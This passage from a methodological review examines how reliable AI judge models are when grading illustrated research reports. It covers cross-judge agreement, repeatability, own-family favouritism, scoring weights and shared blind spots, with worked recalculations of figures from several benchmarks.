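| Huang and colleagues | No separate rating in the main study | None from the main study |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality and consistent style | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Readability, layout, style and support for the text | Average ranks only |

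None of the four studies reports an agreement rate on whether a chart matches its source. This is the hardest property to assess, because the rater must open the cited page and find the numbers. Checking a chart against the paragraph it accompanies is easier, but the researchers who answered the PRISMM-Bench questions still made mistakes.

If raters do not check the sources, they can make the same mistakes as the judge, and each shared mistake counts as agreement. Suppose one report has a polished sales chart with invented numbers, and a rival report has a plain chart with the right ones. If the judge and three busy annotators all prefer the first report, the pair raises the PAR even though all four chose the report with the false chart.

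A better study of figures would give raters the chart, its paragraph and the cited source, and ask narrow questions such as "Does this chart match the source?" and "Does the paragraph describe it correctly?" It would include both correct charts and charts with known errors, and publish the individual answers with kappa for each question. The invented sales chart would then count as an error the judge missed.

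## Whether results hold when the judge model changes

A study of how well a judge model agrees with experts covers only that model, and companies replace their models every few months. When an evaluator switches to a newer judge, the old agreement rates no longer describe the model doing the grading. Benchmark developers therefore also check whether their scores and rankings hold when the judging changes.

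The benchmarks test their judge scores in four ways. Having another model grade the same reports measures cross-judge robustness. Having one model grade the same report several times measures repeatability. Comparing a judge's scores for reports from its own model family with other judges' scores for those reports tests for favouritism. Changing the weights tests only the scoring formula, because the individual judgements stay the same. A benchmark can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

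### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on TVIR-Bench

Ma and colleagues compared the results of their usual judge, GPT-5.2, with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Score | PAR between the two judges | PAR between GPT-5.2 and humans | Pearson between the judges | Spearman between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.96% | 70.00% | 99.42 | 92.86 |
| Visuals | 88.04% | 81.07% | 99.26 | 100.00 |
| Overall | 86.07% | 78.39% | 99.44 | 97.62 |

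Replacing one judge with the other would barely change the ranking of the eight systems. It would more often change which of two reports is preferred, since the judges disagreed on about one pair in seven.

Part of the 88.04% on visuals comes from the scoring rules. A program scores retrieved images, and charts without a usable citation automatically get zero, so these scores don't change with the judge model. The visual pairs are also easier to judge than the text pairs because the systems differ more on visuals. Two judges could therefore agree on most pairs even if they read individual charts quite differently.

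Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached 88% agreement on visuals, but they may not rely on the images to the same degree. In the *MM-JudgeBias* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to missing images far more than GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1. Either GPT-5.2 uses images much better than GPT-5.1 did, or two judges can agree this often even when one relies on the images less.

The two judges also agreed with each other more often than GPT-5.2 agreed with people. They may share some mistakes, or people may be less consistent than models. A rough check using the published rates assumes that every evaluator's score is the report's true quality plus an independent error, and that the two judges are equally accurate. If Ma and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with individual raters, two such judges should agree on about 84% of pairs overall, close to the actual 86%. If they instead compared it with the average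 of three raters, the human scores would be less noisy, so more of the disagreement with people would have to come from the judge. The predicted agreement between judges would then fall to about 75%, and the 11-point gap would suggest that the judges share errors or preferences.

### A stable total with unstable parts

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 140 reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already judged. They report that the average total moved by only 0.30 points, from 36.76 to 37.06. The parts of the score moved much more. The weights and the last column here follow from the benchmark's stated formula:

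| Part of the score | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 20% | 61.89 | 45.82 | −3.21 |
| Textual evidence | 30% | 28.39 | 39.87 | +3.44 |
| Visual Evidence Fidelity | 20% | 38.57 | 26.42 | −2.43 |
| MOSAIC | 30% | 29.44 | 29.53 | +0.03 |

GPT-5.2 scored the writing much lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro did and the citations higher, so the two differences roughly cancelled out. The fidelity scores correspond to 54 passes out of 140 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 with GPT-5.2. The judges therefore disagreed on at least 17 reports, although both had the same written description of the task's images. The MOSAIC averages are almost identical, but two averages can match even if the judges disagree about many individual images.

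The published totals don't follow from these averages. The weighted parts add up to 37.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.27 for GPT-5.2, a drop of 2.17 points, but the paper reports a rise of 0.30.

Gating may explain part of the mismatch, because MOSAIC skips reports that score zero for writing or textual evidence, and a missing result counts as zero in the total. If the published MOSAIC averages leave out those reports, the published totals should be lower than the recomputed ones. That is true for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5.2, whose published total is higher. Missing data could explain a difference in either direction, because the averages may cover different sets of reports. Huang and colleagues also evaluated some fidelity verdicts separately and added them later.

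Another possibility is that the paper mislabelled the rows. An earlier version also lists totals without Visual Evidence Fidelity, 38.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.23 for GPT-5.2, but these are close to the totals recomputed with that metric. The 38.04 also exactly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall leaderboard score, which includes the metric. If the paper swapped the labels for totals with and without Visual Evidence Fidelity, changing the judge lowered the total by 2.8 points, or about 7%. A drop that large would move Gemini 2.5 Pro from 10th to 15th among the 28 systems if the others kept their scores.

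Even a large drop wouldn't change how the systems rank if GPT-5.2 lowered every system's score equally. This test can't show whether it would, because all the reports came from one system.

### Three judges and six systems

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues does compare systems. It used 120 reports from six systems, one per system for each of 20 tasks, and compared the existing scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro with new scores from GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3. All three judges had the same reports, retrieved evidence, prompts and formula. The researchers chose the systems before the new judging, partly to cover different levels of the ranking.

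All three judges put the same system first. Below it, they often disagreed. Huang and colleagues also report Kendall correlations, which depend on how many pairs of systems two rankings place in the same order. Assuming no ties, they translate into these counts:

| Judges compared | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs of systems in opposite order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.3 | 0.943 | 0.867 | 1 |
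| GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3 | 0.771 | 0.600 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.714 | 0.467 | 4 |

Every judge ranked the same system first, so they differed only on the order of the other five. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disagreed on four of the ten pairs among those five, while two random orderings would disagree on five on average. The correlation of 0.714 across all six systems is also weak evidence that the two judges agree, because two random rankings of six systems would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

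Another reported measure is weak evidence that the judges agree. Their top fives shared at least four systems, but any two sets of five chosen from the same six systems must share at least four.

First place is more secure. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 20 tasks and recalculated the rankings. The winner stayed first in 98.4% of samples with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 93.3% with GPT-5.4 and 99.8% with Grok-4.3. With only the 14 research tasks, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 84.5%. The middle ranks varied widely. A company choosing the best of these six systems would make the same choice with any of the judges, but it could not rely on the rankings to decide between third and fourth place.

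### Five judges on text reports

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison of judges, but on reports without figures. Its benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks and 101 rubric items. Five judges rated 45 reports: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two domain experts also rated each report.

They repeated the grading with increasingly detailed instructions. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

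| Instructions to the judge | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Average Pearson correlation with experts | Average PAR with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one overall score | 0.46 | 0.63 | 68% |
| Score five dimensions | 0.32 | 0.66 | 77% |
| Add the detailed rubric items | 0.33 | 0.64 | 76% |
| Add expert guidance for each task | 0.55 | 0.73 | 84% |

When the judges scored five dimensions instead of giving one overall score, they agreed less with one another but matched the experts' preferences more often. If Han and colleagues had chosen the instructions by agreement among the judges, they would have picked the single overall score and matched the experts less often. The judges' rankings of the reports were about equally similar under both methods, so some of the lost agreement probably came from judges using the scale differently.

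Expert guidance improved both kinds of agreement. It lists, as checkable statements, what a good report on the topic must contain. For example, a report on a certain algorithm must prove that the algorithm converges under stated conditions. The judges no longer had to supply this knowledge, so differences in their knowledge mattered less. A comparable guide for the electric vehicle report would give the four quarterly sales figures, so every judge could check the chart and the paragraph against the same numbers.

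Even with the guidance, agreement with the experts depended on the judge model. GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.1. Both values are averages of correlations over only three reports per task, so the exact values are uncertain.

Results varied less between judge models when the questions were narrower. In a separate module, models extract claims and check them against the cited web pages. Han and colleagues ran this module on 90 reports with three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The rankings had an average correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the judgements of report quality. The samples and models differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but judges plausibly disagree less about whether a page contains a number than about whether an analysis is sound.

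### Grading the same report again

Two judges can disagree simply because each is inconsistent. To measure how much one judge varies, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 105 reports five times each, 54 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51 by GPT-5.4. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when grades vary much more between reports than between repeated gradings of the same report, and close to 0 when repeated gradings of one report vary about as much as grades of different reports.

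| Part of the score | Reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 0.295 | 0.153 |
| Textual evidence | 0.884 | 0.702 |
| Visual Evidence Fidelity | 0.273 | 0.506 |
| MOSAIC | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| Overall | 0.709 | 0.614 |

For the Gemini reports, Visual Evidence Fidelity is the least stable check and MOSAIC, the other image check, is the most stable. Visual Evidence Fidelity has a pass mark of 6, so a judge that gives 6 one time and 5 the next changes the result from 100 to 0. MOSAIC averages many small checks and has no pass mark. Its yes-or-no questions also run at temperature 0, which makes a model's output least random, while most other calls run at 0.2.

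MOSAIC's stability may come partly from reports with no images that the module can score, which get zero every time. If the sample includes many such reports alongside others with high scores, the large differences between reports will make the intraclass correlation high, even if the judge varies somewhat on the images it checks. The 0.970 also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that reads 310,000 as 370,000 on every run is perfectly repeatable.

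The low values for writing quality may come partly from the reports being similar. Still, the judge's scores varied a good deal. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread of scores as a share of their average, was about 0.16 for both writing quality and the overall score. If this describes repeated gradings of one report, a report with an average overall score of 50 would typically score about 8 points above or below that average.

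Averaging over 140 tasks reduces random variation of 8 points per report to about 0.7 points in a system's average, and about 1 point in the difference between two systems. The top two systems in MMDR-Bench are 1.18 points apart, so inconsistent judging alone could plausibly account for the gap.

For a single report, an evaluator can average several gradings. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k gradings is

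k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the intraclass correlation for one grading. Starting from the overall value of 0.709, four gradings raise reliability to about 0.91. At 36 cents each, that costs $1.44 per report. Starting from 0.273, the fidelity check would need about 24 gradings to reach 0.90. Each takes only one model call, so this is affordable, but it would be better to find out why the verdict changes. If the written description of the images doesn't cover a claim, averaging will only produce a more precise score for a question that the judge cannot answer.

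### Favouring the judge's own model family

A judge might give higher scores to reports from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble its own output. This is a reasonable concern for MMDR-Bench, where the main judge and the two top systems all come from Google. It is less of a concern for TVIR-Bench because none of the eight systems with visual scores is an OpenAI product, although products such as Genspark and Perplexity may use models from several companies.

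Huang and colleagues tested for favouritism on the 120 identical reports. For each judge, they took the reports from its own family and compared its average score with that of the other two judges:

| Judge | Own-family score minus the other judges' average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.53 |
| Grok-4.3 | +1.61 |

Two judges scored systems from their own model family lower than the other judges did, and one scored them higher. These results don't support the idea that every judge favours its own family, or that Gemini 2.5 Pro inflated the scores of Google's systems.

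They don't rule out favouritism either, because the comparison doesn't adjust for how strict each judge is in general. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored reports from other families 6 points lower than the other judges did. Scoring Gemini reports only 3.41 points lower would then give them a relative advantage of 2.59 points. Similarly, Grok-4.3's +1.61 might only mean that it scores all reports leniently. A better test would subtract each judge's gap on other families' reports from its gap on its own family's reports. With just six systems, it would still be hard to tell whether a judge favours a model family or one system's style.

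The earlier rescoring of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports has the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own writing 16 points higher than GPT-5.2 did, and its own textual evidence 11 points lower. The higher writing score could be favouritism, but without reports from another model family, we can't tell whether either gap is specific to Gemini's own reports or reflects how the two judges score reports in general.

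### Changing the weights

The ranking can change even when the judge's verdicts don't, because it also depends on how much each part of the score counts. Huang and colleagues moved 10 percentage points of weight from one of their three modules to another, in all six possible ways. The top three systems stayed the same each time, and the rankings of all 28 systems had an average correlation of 0.978 with the official one. With equal weights, the top two systems swapped places.

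Larger changes to the formula had larger effects. A weighted average allows a strong part of a report to make up for a weak one, which is questionable if one false chart is enough to make a reader distrust the page. Suppose report A scores 80 for writing, 80 for evidence and 10 for its images, and report B scores 55 for all three. The official weights give

A = 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59

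and B = 55, so A wins. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, which makes a low score harder to offset. With the same weights, it gives A about 43 and leaves B at 55.

When Huang and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with a geometric mean, its correlation with the official ranking was 0.938. The correlation was 0.871 with a harmonic mean, which lowers the score more for weak parts, and 0.755 with a score limited by the weakest part. The winner and the top three stayed the same under every method. These calculations are approximate because the module averages come from a later run than the official totals.

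TVIR-Bench weights text and visuals equally in its official score. Based on the published averages, the order of all eight systems stays the same for any visual weight from about 32% to 100%. The text scores are so close together that the visual scores largely decide the ranking, so it depends heavily on whether the judge assesses figures correctly. Changing what the visual score includes can matter more than changing its weight, since Claude with search and Genspark swap places when Chart-Source Consistency is left out.

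### Panels of judges

Evaluators can combine several judges instead of choosing one. In the study by Han and colleagues, a single judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.56 with expert guidance, while the average of all five judges reached 0.87. Averaging repeated gradings produces the same gain, but combining different models has the added advantage that they may make different mistakes.

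*UniWeaver* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three models to score illustrated guides, such as recipes and packing lists, on 120 tasks. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each grade every criterion twice, giving 0 if it is not met, 0.5 if it is partly met and 1 if it is met. If the judges' ratings differ by one level, the lower one counts, and if they differ by more, the score is 0.

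| Ratings from the three judges | Average | Score in UniWeaver-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Under this rule, one lenient judge cannot raise a score unless the other two agree. This is useful here because a DeepSeek judge might conceivably favour the best-scoring system, which was trained on 10,000 plans written by another DeepSeek model. However, one strict or error-prone judge can lower any score on its own.

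If a panel of three judges rejects a chart whenever any one of them does, its accuracy depends on whether the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose a chart contradicts its paragraph and each judge has a 30% chance of missing it. With independent errors, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they always miss the same charts, the panel misses 30%, just as a single judge would. But independent errors also make the panel reject more good charts. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of them independently, the panel wrongly rejects 27%.

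### Judges with the same blind spot

Imagine two judges that accept images but ignore them completely. They read three reports on electric vehicles. Report A has the most fluent text, but its chart shows sales falling where the text claims that they rose. Experts who check the charts mark it down:

| Report | First judge | Second judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 |
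| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The two judges agree on every pair, and their scores have a correlation of 1. They would give the same scores if rerun, and neither favours its own family more than the other does. Yet they agree with the experts on only one pair in three, and their scores would not change if someone replaced every chart with an unrelated photo. Measuring only the agreement between judges would not reveal this fault. Disagreement is more informative, because when one judge calls a chart consistent with its paragraph and another calls it contradictory, at least one of them is wrong and a person should check the chart against the text.

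Real judges also share weaknesses. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked six multimodal judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered the same questions, such as how appealing a meal looked. The two groups often disagreed, but the annotators within each group were fairly consistent.

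All six judges gave few low ratings, with only 6% to 16% of their ratings a 1 or a 2 on the five-point scale. On the 213 images that the American annotators rated 2 or lower on average, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 at most 24% of the time. All six also matched the Chinese annotators better than the American ones, whether an American or a Chinese company had made the model. Much of this came from the judges' leniency, because the Chinese annotators tended to give the higher ratings on the disputed images. Showing the judges five rated examples, one for each point on the scale, did not correct the shortage of low ratings. An evaluator who replaced one of these judges with another would get similar results and might find that reassuring. The study used single pictures and asked about matters of taste, so it doesn't show that judges make the same errors about charts. But if they were also reluctant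 to give charts low scores, they would rate bad charts too highly.

Several judges can agree on scores even if they all ignore the charts. The swap test can reveal this shared blind spot by replacing the original charts with ones that contradict the text. If all the judges keep their scores after the swap, their agreement on the original reports is no evidence that they checked the charts.

The judges in the TVIR-Bench and MMDR-Bench comparisons all predate the current GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5 families, so their agreement rates cannot be assumed to apply to the newer models. A newer model might agree less with GPT-5.2 because it catches false charts that GPT-5.2 missed. Evaluators who require a new judge to reproduce the old rankings could therefore reject a more accurate judge.
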